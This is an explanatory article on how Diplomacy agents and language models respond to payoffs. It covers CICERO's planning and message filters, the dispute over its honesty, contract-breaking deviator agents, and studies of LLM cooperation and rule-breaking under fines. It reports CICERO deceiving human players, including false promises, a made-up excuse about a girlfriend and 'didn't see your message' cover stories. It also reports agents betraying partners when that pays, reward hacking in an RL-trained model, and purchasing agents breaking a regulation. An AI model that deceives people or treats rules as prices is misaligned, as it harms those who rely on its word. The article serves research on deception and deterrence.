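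CICERO's messages are controlled by intents, which are sets of planned orders for CICERO and the player it is writing to. The team labeled every message in the training data with the orders it most likely implied, so the model learned to write messages that fit a given plan. For an intent in which CICERO moves into Bulgaria with the other player's help, it might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" CICERO's half of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient's half, it picks the plausible orders that would help CICERO most. It recomputes the plan after every message it sends or receives, so a message that was accurate when CICERO sent it can become a broken promise by the end of the turn.

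**Predicting the other players.** CICERO uses piKL with an anchor τ that depends on the conversation. It runs piKL separately for each other player because each pair's talks are private. It draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it scales up when the position is uncertain. A value network estimates the payoff of each combination of orders by predicting the final score from the resulting board.

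The team illustrates this with a position where CICERO, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that France leave Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

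A policy trained only by imitation is easier to fool. In another position, the imitation policy gave England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not done, and the policy gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as a sign of one. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO's planning removes this weakness.

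**Choosing a move.** CICERO then picks the action *a* that maximizes

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

This is still the piKL objective. For an agent that picks one action with certainty, the divergence from τ is −log τ(a), so subtracting λ times the divergence adds λ log τ(a). CICERO's own λ of 0.003 is near the bottom of the range it uses to predict other players, so it assumes that they mostly give τ more weight than it does.

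Suppose the human-like policy keeps a promise 99% of the time and breaks it 1% of the time. The anchor then favors keeping it by 0.003 × log 99, or about 0.014, so CICERO breaks the promise if it expects that to raise its final score by more than 1.4 percentage points. Capturing one more center on the last turn was worth almost 7 points in the scoring example above. At λ = 0.3, the threshold would be 138 points, which is more than the score for winning a game.

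The anchor also limits which orders CICERO considers. CICERO evaluates only about 35 sets of orders per player, and it selects them partly by how likely a human would be to give them after the same conversation. If a profitable betrayal is not among them, CICERO never evaluates it.

**Filtering messages.** The language model often makes mistakes, so CICERO checks each draft before sending it. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and they rejected about 53% of drafts in league play. Another filter removes messages that make CICERO's planned orders less likely. When the stakes are high enough, CICERO drafts eight messages, estimates how each would affect its own expected score by changing the recipient's orders, and discards the three lowest-scoring ones. Payoffs therefore influence what CICERO says as well as its moves, but only through what the recipient is likely to do that turn.

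### What reinforcement learning contributed

CICERO's self-play games contained no messages because the team thought simulating conversations would take too much computation for reinforcement learning. The anchor was a policy trained on the combined orders of all the players in human games. Allies who have talked tend to give matching orders, so this policy reflects some effects of negotiation without processing any text. The anchor strength in training was 0.03, ten times the value CICERO uses for its own final choice.

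| Part of CICERO | How the team trained it | Takes messages as input? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Imitating human messages | Yes |
| Human-like policy τ | Imitating human orders | Yes |
| Nonsense classifiers | Telling human messages from corrupted ones | Yes |
| Value network | Reinforcement learning in anchored self-play | No |
| Network that proposes orders | Reinforcement learning in anchored self-play | No |

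CICERO scored 32.0% against six agents that only imitated humans. Its score fell to 25.8% when the team replaced its value network with one trained only on human games. Reinforcement learning of the value network therefore accounts for about a third of CICERO's lead over the 14.3% benchmark in these games. Planning and talking produced much of the rest, and a version that sent no messages scored only 13.7%.

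However, those imitation agents are a poor substitute for people. CICERO's score against them rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages, and switching off the intents did not lower its score. The imitation agents had learned to associate frequent messages with friendly players, and responded more to the number of messages than to their content.

### The league results

From August 19 to October 13, 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league, and nobody told its opponents that they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. (The value-network experiment has the same 25.8% figure by coincidence.) CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

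Talking helped CICERO coordinate. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and that move took place. CICERO averaged 2.6 of these supports per game, compared with about 2.1 if it had kept the orders it planned before each turn's talks. The human players averaged 3.5, so CICERO cooperated less effectively than they did, even though it beat most of them.

### How far ahead CICERO looks

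CICERO meets the definition of payoff-responsive almost by construction, because it switches to a different move if its value network's estimate for that move rises enough. It is less clear whether future punishment can restrain CICERO.

According to its developers, CICERO reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and does not model how its messages might affect relationships later in the game. It can account for retaliation only through its value network, which receives the board and recent orders but no messages. If attacked players tend to hit back, the network can learn that an attack lowers the attacker's prospects. But two attacks that leave the same board and order history get the same value, even if only one of them broke a promise. CICERO therefore cannot anticipate the extra anger that breaking a promise may cause. If the victim complains after the attack,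 CICERO can take those messages into account in its predictions for the next turn.

League games also ended on schedule after the game year 1908, so players could not retaliate if CICERO betrayed them in the last turn. Anonymity made it hard for them to retaliate in the next game.

### Language models as Diplomacy players

CICERO's language model wrote messages while other networks handled the strategy. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the orders instead. They had an older imitation agent play games and used piKL to estimate the value of its possible moves. They then fine-tuned the language model to reproduce piKL's recommended policy one unit at a time, so it never had to choose among all the combinations of orders at once. Fine-tuning raised the model's score against six copies of the imitation agent from 9.9% to 29.4%.

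In a pool of agents playing without search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and CICERO 20.8%, although DipLLM used about 1.5% as much training data. These were no-press games, so the comparison covers only the part of CICERO that chooses moves. DipLLM did not train on dialogue. It also did not learn from its own games, a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

DipLLM also handles payoffs differently from CICERO, which estimates them on every turn and whose value network takes the scoring system as an input. DipLLM's training data reflected payoffs, but during play it chooses orders directly from the board position, relying on the stored results of another system's payoff calculations. If the scoring system changed, DipLLM would probably play the same way until its developers retrained it.

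A model no longer needs special training to play the full game, including messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) presents software that describes the board in text well enough for a 24-billion-parameter model to finish games reliably without fine-tuning. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) builds on that software to train Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on both its orders and its messages.

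The reward was 1 point for each supply center gained and minus 1 for each one lost, with a smaller bonus for holding more centers than at the start. The model also earned 0.02 points for each message sent while negotiating moves, so 50 messages earned as much as the 1 point for gaining a center. Training did not penalize drift from the original model, which corresponds to λ = 0, though each run lasted only 25 updates. Games stopped after ten phases, so the model lost no reward for a betrayal if the victim would have retaliated only after that.

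Only one of the two runs improved the model's play. In that run, the model's language changed along with its score. Automated judges could tell early messages from late ones more accurately when given features to look for, such as questions that gather intelligence or proposals to divide the map into "your area" and "my area". Yan and colleagues also found reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The results show that reinforcement learning can change how a model negotiates in Diplomacy. But Yan and colleagues did not vary the payoffs, so the experiment does not show whether the trained model would keep more of its promises if breaking them reduced its reward more.

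## Whether Diplomacy agents break promises when it pays

CICERO's planning rule allows it to break a promise whenever the expected gain in its final score outweighs a small penalty for departing from human-like play. Meta nevertheless described the agent as honest, and critics responded with transcripts in which it misled its allies. CICERO's games show how it treated its promises, but nobody varied what it stood to gain or lose by breaking them. DeepMind researchers came closer to that in a separate 2022 project. They built Diplomacy agents that punish broken agreements and measured how often an agent could still gain by breaking one.

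### Meta's claim of honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". As one of several steps toward this, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest from the training data of the model that labeled each training message with the orders it implied. Human lies could have corrupted those labels. A turn looked dishonest if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was likely to follow it.

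During play, CICERO based each message on the orders it planned to give that turn, even though this risked warning a player it was about to attack. Expert players reviewed its unfiltered messages in 126 positions and judged 93% of them consistent with its plan. In another test, the filter for messages that contradict the plan caught 65% of the contradictions, but there were only 20 in the test set.

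Messages from Meta's agent CICERO usually match its plan for the current turn when it sends them. But when CICERO discusses next year's moves, the orders behind the message come from a model that imitates human players, and its planner chooses its moves again when next year arrives. Only the small pull toward human-like play then favors keeping the promise.

### The transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute Meta's claim in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, an AI system can deceive even if it has no beliefs or goals of its own.

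Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. They call this premeditated deception. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops and soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England. CICERO finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

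In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to betray it. On another occasion, Meta's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, and CICERO told a player it had been away because it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, as writing that the agent would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The examples above refute that statement, at least if "intentionally" covers any attack that CICERO's planner chose. They are weaker evidence against the claim that CICERO was "largely honest", because it sent more than 5,000 messages in its 40 league games and a handful of chosen cases can't show how often it misled people.

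### Changed plans and false promises

CICERO could be honest in Meta's sense and still break its word, because it recomputes its plan after every message. Suppose it tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel, and Germany then offers to support an attack there. CICERO may now plan to attack without telling England. A correction would help England defend itself, so it might be blocked by CICERO's value filter, which discards drafts that look likely to lower CICERO's own score.

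This explanation fits the troop-free zone well, and it could fit the attack on Russia. Park and colleagues argue that it can't account for the North Sea promise, because CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. That order of events rules out a simple change of mind, but it doesn't show that CICERO worked out that a false promise would leave England undefended. CICERO's design suggests that the promise could have come about in less calculated ways.

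One possible explanation is that CICERO made its promise conditional on a later event. Its plan for the current turn may have done little to constrain such a promise, leaving the language model to write what a human player might write in that position, and human players in that position often lie. The filter for contradictions also missed about a third of them. In league games, a separate machine handled CICERO's conversation with each player, so its messages to England could lag slightly behind what it had just agreed with Germany.

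However, the value filter favors falsehoods that help CICERO. If CICERO is about to attack England and the language model happens to draft a reassuring message, that message should score well because it makes England less likely to defend. If it also passes the filter for contradictions, CICERO is more likely to send it than a message that reveals the attack. CICERO can therefore send useful lies more often than the language model would produce them by chance, even though no component is designed to lie.

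The distinction matters for deterrence, though it makes little difference to England. When CICERO drops a promise because a better attack has become available, it is responding to payoffs, and a large enough expected loss would stop it. A false statement that the language model copied from human conversation is a habit rather than a response to payoffs. CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend is almost certainly a habit of this kind. Bakhtin and colleagues had noticed that the model invented details about its personal life, because human players often mention theirs, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem.

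### Silence instead of lies

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who also worked on CICERO, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that CICERO generally did not lie about what it was doing. When it planned to attack a player, its filters rejected honest drafts because they would have revealed the attack, so CICERO sent that player nothing. It also sometimes went quiet when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested one less favorable to CICERO.

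On the following turn, CICERO often opened with a line such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it picked this up from human players, who often say it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. Players often forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, though CICERO was by then in a much better position.

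This account is a recollection rather than a count, and it goes somewhat further than the published design. The value filter discards only some drafts, so it would not produce complete silence by itself. But the account explains how an agent that rarely states a false plan can still betray people effectively. The excuse is a false statement about the past, so a filter that compares messages with current orders would not be expected to catch it. The excuse also weakens the victim's retaliation, which deterrence relies on. CICERO's planner did not take that benefit into account.

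Diplodocus betrayed Zijlstra, who was playing Austria, in a similar way in the game where it moved early into an Austrian home center. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's in place, which had no tactical use and looked like an offer to work together. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. An agent that almost purely maximizes its estimated payoff would behave this way if cooperating had the higher payoff until Austria was exposed, but one game recounted from memory can't establish that this was the reason.

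### Counting broken commitments

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often CICERO and its human opponents broke their word. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the remaining places. In total, people filled 69 places and CICERO filled 99. CICERO won 20 of the games, and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

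The players knew they were facing an AI, unlike those in Meta's league. They labeled the messages they sent as true, neutral or lies, and labeled the messages they received by whether they thought the sender was lying.

To find broken promises, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into a formal notation and pick out any move the sender promised to make. If the sender's final orders didn't include that move, the program counted a broken promise.

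| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages | Recipient suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | n/a |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | n/a |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

CICERO broke its commitments to people roughly half to two-thirds as often per message as people broke theirs. But it also sent about twice as many messages, some 205 per player per game compared with 107 for humans. The number of detected broken commitments per player per game was therefore nearly equal, at 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for humans. The rate per promise made would be a better measure than either, since many messages contain no promise.

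The detector also makes many mistakes. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and agreed with 20 of its 39 detections, a precision of 0.51. They found 28 genuine cases, so its recall, the share of genuine cases it caught, was 0.71. If these error rates were the same for all players, they would change the size of the figures but not which players appear to break more commitments.

But they may well differ. The program only recognizes commitments to particular moves, so it probably misses more deception by humans, who often lie about relationships, for instance by accepting an alliance they don't intend to honor. It also can't detect the silences that Zijlstra describes.

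The figures don't settle the argument about the North Sea either. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared each message with the sender's final orders and deliberately counted a commitment as broken even if the sender had changed plans without telling anyone. In some of CICERO's 53 cases, the message may have been accurate when CICERO sent it. Comparing each message with CICERO's plan at that moment would separate those cases from promises that were false from the start.

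People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but their suspicions were unreliable. Recipients took 162 messages between humans for lies, and the senders had labeled only five of those as lies. Players could also usually tell by the end of a game which opponents were CICERO, so some of the extra suspicion may be distrust of a machine.

The lies that people admitted to are more informative about deterrence. People labeled about 5% of their messages to CICERO as lies (273 messages), but only about 2% of their messages to other humans (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO more because they believed it didn't hold grudges. If so, they behaved as deterrence theory predicts when punishment is weak. Their belief was largely right, since CICERO's value network has no information about broken promises.

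These rates don't show whether CICERO breaks promises because it gains from doing so. It may have kept most of its commitments only because breaking them would have gained it nothing. Testing this requires changing the consequences of breaking a promise and seeing whether CICERO's behavior changes.

### Contracts between agents

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) varied the consequences of breaking a promise by changing the agents' partners. They started with networks that had learned to play without messages, first by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning. They then stopped training these networks and added a way for agents to make agreements.

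The agents don't use English. A contract between two players restricts the orders that each may give on the next turn, and the researchers tested two types:

- A **peace contract** forbids each player to enter a province that the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply center that the other owns, or to help anyone else do so. It takes effect if both players propose it.
- An **exact-moves contract** lists every order that both players will give. A player can propose one to each opponent but can choose only one contract per turn, and it takes effect if the other party chooses it too.

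An agent evaluates a contract by simulating the next turn many times and using the frozen networks to estimate each player's chance of winning afterward. With exact-moves contracts, it looks for the one that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over having no contract. This rule, the Nash bargaining solution, favors contracts that the other player has reason to accept. For example, a contract that raises both players' chances by 3 percentage points (3 × 3 = 9) beats one that raises one player's chance by 5 points and the other's by 1 (5 × 1 = 5).

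When everyone kept their contracts, agents that could make exact-moves contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't, and peace contracts gave an advantage of up to 56%. The researchers then allowed agents to break their contracts and compared six types of agent.

| Agent | How it treats contracts |
|---|---|
| Baseline negotiator | Keeps its contracts and assumes that its partners will do the same |
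| Simple deviator | Agrees to contracts, then chooses its orders as if it hadn't |
| Conditional deviator | Assumes that its partners will keep their side, and breaks its own whenever that raises its estimated chance of winning |
| Binary negotiator | Keeps its contracts, but makes no more with a partner that has broken one |
| Sanctioning agent | Keeps its contracts, but works against a partner that has broken one for the rest of the game |
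| Learned deviator | Keeps its contracts until breaking one looks profitable enough and retaliation looks weak enough, then acts as a conditional deviator |

A sanctioning agent normally maximizes V_i, its own estimated chance of winning. After player j breaks a contract with it, it maximizes

V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the offender's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about reducing it. The experiments used α = 1. An agent with this setting will give up 2 percentage points of its own chance of winning if doing so costs the offender more than 2.

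### What punishment changed

Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as baseline negotiators, which never retaliate, but did much worse against agents that responded to broken contracts. Binary negotiators, which respond only by refusing further deals, sharply reduced the deviators' advantage, although deviators could still come out ahead when few of the other players were binary negotiators. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won much more often than the deviators.

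Punishment cannot deter a payoff-responsive agent if the agent's forecasts omit it. The conditional deviator compares the estimated value of breaking a contract with the value of keeping it and chooses the option with the higher value. But the networks behind its estimates learned from games without contracts, so the estimates leave out the sanctions that a breach will trigger. The agent therefore breaks contracts early in the game for slight gains and is punished until the end, which makes the breaches unprofitable. CICERO's value network has a similar gap.

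The learned deviator makes up for this omission with two thresholds. One applies to φ, the immediate increase in its chance of winning if it breaks its contracts this turn. The other applies to ψ, a rough measure of how much it has to fear from retaliation:

ψ = min(V_j, 1 − V_i − V_j).

Here V_i is the deviator's chance of winning after the breach, and V_j is that of its strongest contract partner. A partner with little chance of winning usually has few units and can't do much damage. The other players' combined chance of winning is 1 − V_i − V_j. If this is small, the deviator and its partner are the only serious contenders, and the partner already has a strong reason to fight the deviator, so breaking the contract makes little difference.

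Suppose the partner has a 25% chance of winning. If the deviator has 20%, the other players have 55% between them, and ψ is 0.25. If the deviator has 70%, the others have only 5%, and ψ falls to 0.05 even though the partner's chance is unchanged.

The deviator breaks its first contract when φ rises above one threshold while ψ is below the other. Since sanctioning agents never forgive, it effectively has one chance to betray each of them, and the problem is to choose the right moment. Kramár and colleagues tried a grid of threshold pairs, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair. Every game had one deviator and six sanctioning agents. The best settings gave these results:

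| | Peace contracts | Exact-moves contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Deviator's win rate in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Deviator's advantage over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantages in the last row are relative, so if every game has one winner, a 1.7% advantage means the deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent about 14.3%. With 40,000 games, the standard error of such a win rate is nearly 0.2 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain much of the gap, especially because the researchers picked the best of many settings.

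The 53% win rate overstates the effect of betrayal, because the deviator waits for a favorable position and would often have won anyway.

In a 110-turn game with one contract per turn, breaking 0.3% of contracts means about one breach every three games. Many of the contracts kept were probably never worth breaking. The low rate shows how rarely betrayal pays against partners that punish it, since the same search could have selected thresholds that led to constant betrayal. A learned deviator that breaks a contract for any gain, however strong its partners are, is a conditional deviator, and that policy does very well against players that don't retaliate.

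### Why it betrays late

The learned deviator behaves much as game theory predicts a payoff-maximizing player would. The gain φ corresponds to T − R, the one-round gain from cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The loss from sanctions depends on how much harm the sanctioning agents can still do, which ψ estimates, and on how many turns they have left.

Early in the game, the deviator has several capable partners and most of the game ahead of it, so a small gain isn't worth making enemies of them. By turn 82 of 101, on average, a breach can bring a large gain, and the remaining partners are too weak or have too little time to respond effectively. An agent that kept its contracts out of habit would have no reason to stop at that point. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes also keep their promises for most of the game before one decisive betrayal.

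By backward induction, a predictable betrayal near the end of the game could undo all the earlier agreements. This doesn't happen in the experiment because sanctioning agents react only to breaches that have already occurred.

### How far the result extends

The experiment is better evidence about what pays than about what reinforcement learning teaches. The networks that choose the deviator's moves and estimate its chances had already been trained without contracts. The search adjusted only two numbers, and the researchers had chosen what those numbers would measure. They gave the deviator measures of the gain from cheating and the danger of retaliation, whereas a language model playing against a partner that punishes has to learn from its own rewards that retaliation matters.

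A more flexible agent might also find better ways to cheat. The learned deviator can't choose its victims based on who will retaliate, make contracts to set up a later betrayal, or offer an excuse afterward as CICERO did. A stronger deviator might therefore gain more than the learned deviator's 1% to 2% advantage against the same opponents.

Sanctioning is also easier for these agents than for people. A contract specifies exactly which orders it allows, so an agent always knows whether its partner has broken it. Promises in ordinary language are much harder to check. The detector's precision was 0.51, so an agent that punished every breach it reported would punish an innocent partner about half the time, and it would miss more than a quarter of real breaches. Both errors weaken deterrence because they narrow the difference between how the agent treats honest and dishonest partners.

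Selfish agents might not keep punishing betrayal. Kramár and colleagues programmed the sanctioning agents to retaliate even when this reduced their own chances of winning. When they examined what would happen if such agents could change their behavior, they found that a population of them is near an equilibrium but not at one, because each agent has some incentive to break contracts itself. When many players break contracts, punishing them all hurts an agent's chances of winning enough that it may do better by stopping. If enough agents stop, betrayal becomes advantageous again.

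The researchers suggest having the same agents play many games together, or carrying their reputations from one game to the next, so that agents have more to lose later if they break a promise now. Automatically seized deposits, like the collateral in Qazi's networks, would avoid the problem by penalizing broken promises without relying on future games.

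## How language models respond to payoffs without training on strategic games

Every language model, including the one Yan and colleagues trained on Diplomacy, has behavioral tendencies before game training begins. Measuring what game training adds requires knowing how models respond to payoffs beforehand. The experiments in this section used models as their developers released them. The researchers did no game training of their own, though some developers may have included games in their training data.

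### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

A payoff-maximizing player makes the same choices whether a table lists its payoffs in dollars or in cents. Multiplying every number by 100 doesn't change which of two options has the higher payoff. It also doesn't change the threshold for cooperating with a grim-trigger partner, because that threshold is a ratio of payoff differences.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. The players in its prisoner's dilemma are suspects under interrogation. A player receives a penalty of 0 for defecting alone, 2 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 10 for cooperating alone. In the English prompt, the player's goal is to keep its total penalty low over ten rounds. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by each of ten numbers, from 0.01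 to 1,000. For each multiplier, each of five models played 200 games against copies of itself, spread over five languages. Each player's prompt also gave it a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative at five of the ten multipliers. The last column covers all ten.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Highest minus lowest |
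|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 41.1% | 9.5 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 63.6 points |

Chance is very unlikely to explain any of the five ranges, so none of these models behaves like the ideal player. They could still be noisy choosers. Under the formula for anchored choice, raising the payoffs has the same effect as lowering λ. A model with a fixed λ would follow its anchor when the penalties are tiny and the payoffs when the penalties are huge, so its cooperation rate would change with the multiplier.

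But the formula also predicts that a model's cooperation should move steadily toward either 0% or 100% as the multiplier grows. Grok and GPT mostly cooperate more at larger multipliers, Qwen cooperates slightly less, and Claude and Gemini go up and down. Differences in direction between models don't alone contradict the formula, since a model could assign a higher value to cooperating if it predicts that its partner will cooperate in return.

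The sizes of the changes in cooperation are harder to reconcile with a fixed λ. GPT's cooperation rate rises from 43.8% to 57.6% as the multiplier increases from 0.01 to 1. If a fixed λ explained that rise, the rate would reach about 99.5% at a multiplier of 10, but the actual rate is 63.3%. At a multiplier of 1,000, defecting lowers a player's penalty in the current round by at least 2,000 points, yet no model's average cooperation rate is close to 0%, and only Grok's is anywhere near 100%.

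The personas cause a similar problem for the formula. An instruction such as "You are selfish" would belong to the anchor, so its influence should fade as the payoffs grow. But at a multiplier of 1,000, switching the persona still changed cooperation by 57 percentage points in Qwen and by 21 to 23 points in Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The personas didn't affect cooperation in a consistent direction. Over all multipliers, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time as a "selfish" player and 7% of the time as a "cooperative" one. Han and colleagues think the story may be ambiguous, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the interrogator. At the two smallest multipliers, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona. Claude and Gemini switched to the expected direction at larger multipliers, although the story and the incentives stayed the same.

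Grok playing in English comes closest to a noisy chooser. Its cooperation rises from 14% at the smallest multiplier to 100% at a multiplier of 10, but falls to 72% at 100 and returns to 100% at 1,000. A model that was weighing payoffs would have no reason to cooperate less at 100 than at 10 or 1,000. The models may be reacting to the numerals themselves, since fractional payoffs are rare in ordinary text. However, formatting alone doesn't explain the changes in cooperation. In a check on Gemini, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by only about 1 point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10.

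Many of the same researchers had found similar differences among older models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10. As the penalties shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a weak and inconsistent pattern. With small penalties and Vietnamese instructions, Claude apparently misread the task and tried to maximize its penalties.

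### Changing what cooperation costs

Rescaling payoffs shows whether a model responds to numbers that shouldn't matter, but not whether it responds when the incentives change. Huynh and colleagues also tested this second kind of response with a public goods game, in which each of three players either kept 10 tokens or contributed them to a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the players, whether or not they had contributed.

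A contributor gets back 3.67 of its 10 tokens when the factor is 1.1 and 9.67 when it is 2.9, so the higher factor cuts its loss from 6.33 tokens to 0.33. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more often when the factor was higher, in both English and Vietnamese and in most rounds.

This response is in the profitable direction, but a payoff-maximizing player would contribute nothing in any of the three versions of a game with a known end. The response could also come from a tendency to help the group. A higher factor raises the total that the other two players receive from each contribution, from 7.33 tokens to 19.33, so a model with that tendency would contribute more even if it ignored its own costs. Raising a contributor's own return while holding the others' return fixed would separate the two explanations.

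The persona again had a large effect. When the prompt described the players as selfish, the models contributed about 2% of the time or less.

### Fines, audits and the wording of a rule

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested incentives closer to the fines and deposits that designers of agent systems have in mind. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. An environmental regulation required the supplier to be certified. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

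Some prompts mentioned no fine. The others described one of three levels of enforcement: an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" audit with a $4,800 fine, or a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine. Obeying and breaking the rule have the same expected cost when the audit probability equals the saving from breaking the rule divided by the fine, which is 100%, 50% and 33% at the three levels. An agent that only minimized expected cost should break the rule at the first level and obey it at the third. The researchers raised the fine and the chance of an audit together, so their results can't show which mattered.

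The wording also varied. One version commanded the company to use certified suppliers, another stated neutrally that a regulation covered such purchases, and a third explicitly permitted any supplier but warned that uncertified ones might cost extra. The table shows how often seven of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Neutral, no fine | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Permission, large fine |
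|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 100% | 34% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 19% | 83% | 62% | 27% |

Gemini shows the clearest sign of deterrence. Under the command wording, its compliance rose from 34% with the small fine to 100% with the large one. Its drop from 100% with no fine to 34% with the small one is more surprising, because adding a fine can't make breaking a rule more profitable. With the neutral wording, the small fine lowered compliance in six of the twelve models, including Kimi K2.5 (from 93% to 40%) and Grok (from 60% to 8%).

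Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centers in which more parents picked up their children late after the centers introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. A more calculating agent could also comply less after a fine is announced. If the prompt doesn't mention enforcement, the agent has to guess how severe it is, and learning that audits are unlikely and fines small may lower its estimate. Under either explanation, announcing too small a fine may lead to less compliance than announcing none.

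Wording changed behavior about as much as enforcement did. With no fine, replacing the command with the neutral statement reduced Gemma's compliance by 68 percentage points and GLM's by 64, but left Qwen's at 100%. With the large fine, Gemini always complied under the command but only 18% of the time when it had permission not to. The permission may have made the model doubt that the fine would apply, but an agent comparing expected costs would still need a good reason to ignore a likely loss of $7,200.

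The company pays the fine in this experiment, and the agent has a reason to consider it only because its instructions emphasize cost. Other instructions can easily override that reason. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, all twelve models complied 9% of the time or less under the neutral wording with a small fine. News that another company had been fined raised compliance in some models, from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. The stated fine didn't change, so the news may have made punishment seem more likely, or it may just have reminded the models that the rule was serious. These differences are too large to be noise, even with only 25 trials per condition.

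### Punishment by other players

In repeated-game deterrence, the punisher is another player rather than an auditor. People respond strongly to this kind of punishment in public goods games. In the human comparison data in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), people contributed an average of 3.0 out of 20 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

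Teo ran the same game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 tokens on net. In the version with punishment, a player can then pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Adding punishment raised human contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

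In several of the models, this apparent failure of deterrence was partly due to whom the players punished. In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more received more punishment, so a player that learned from this would have had good reason to contribute less.

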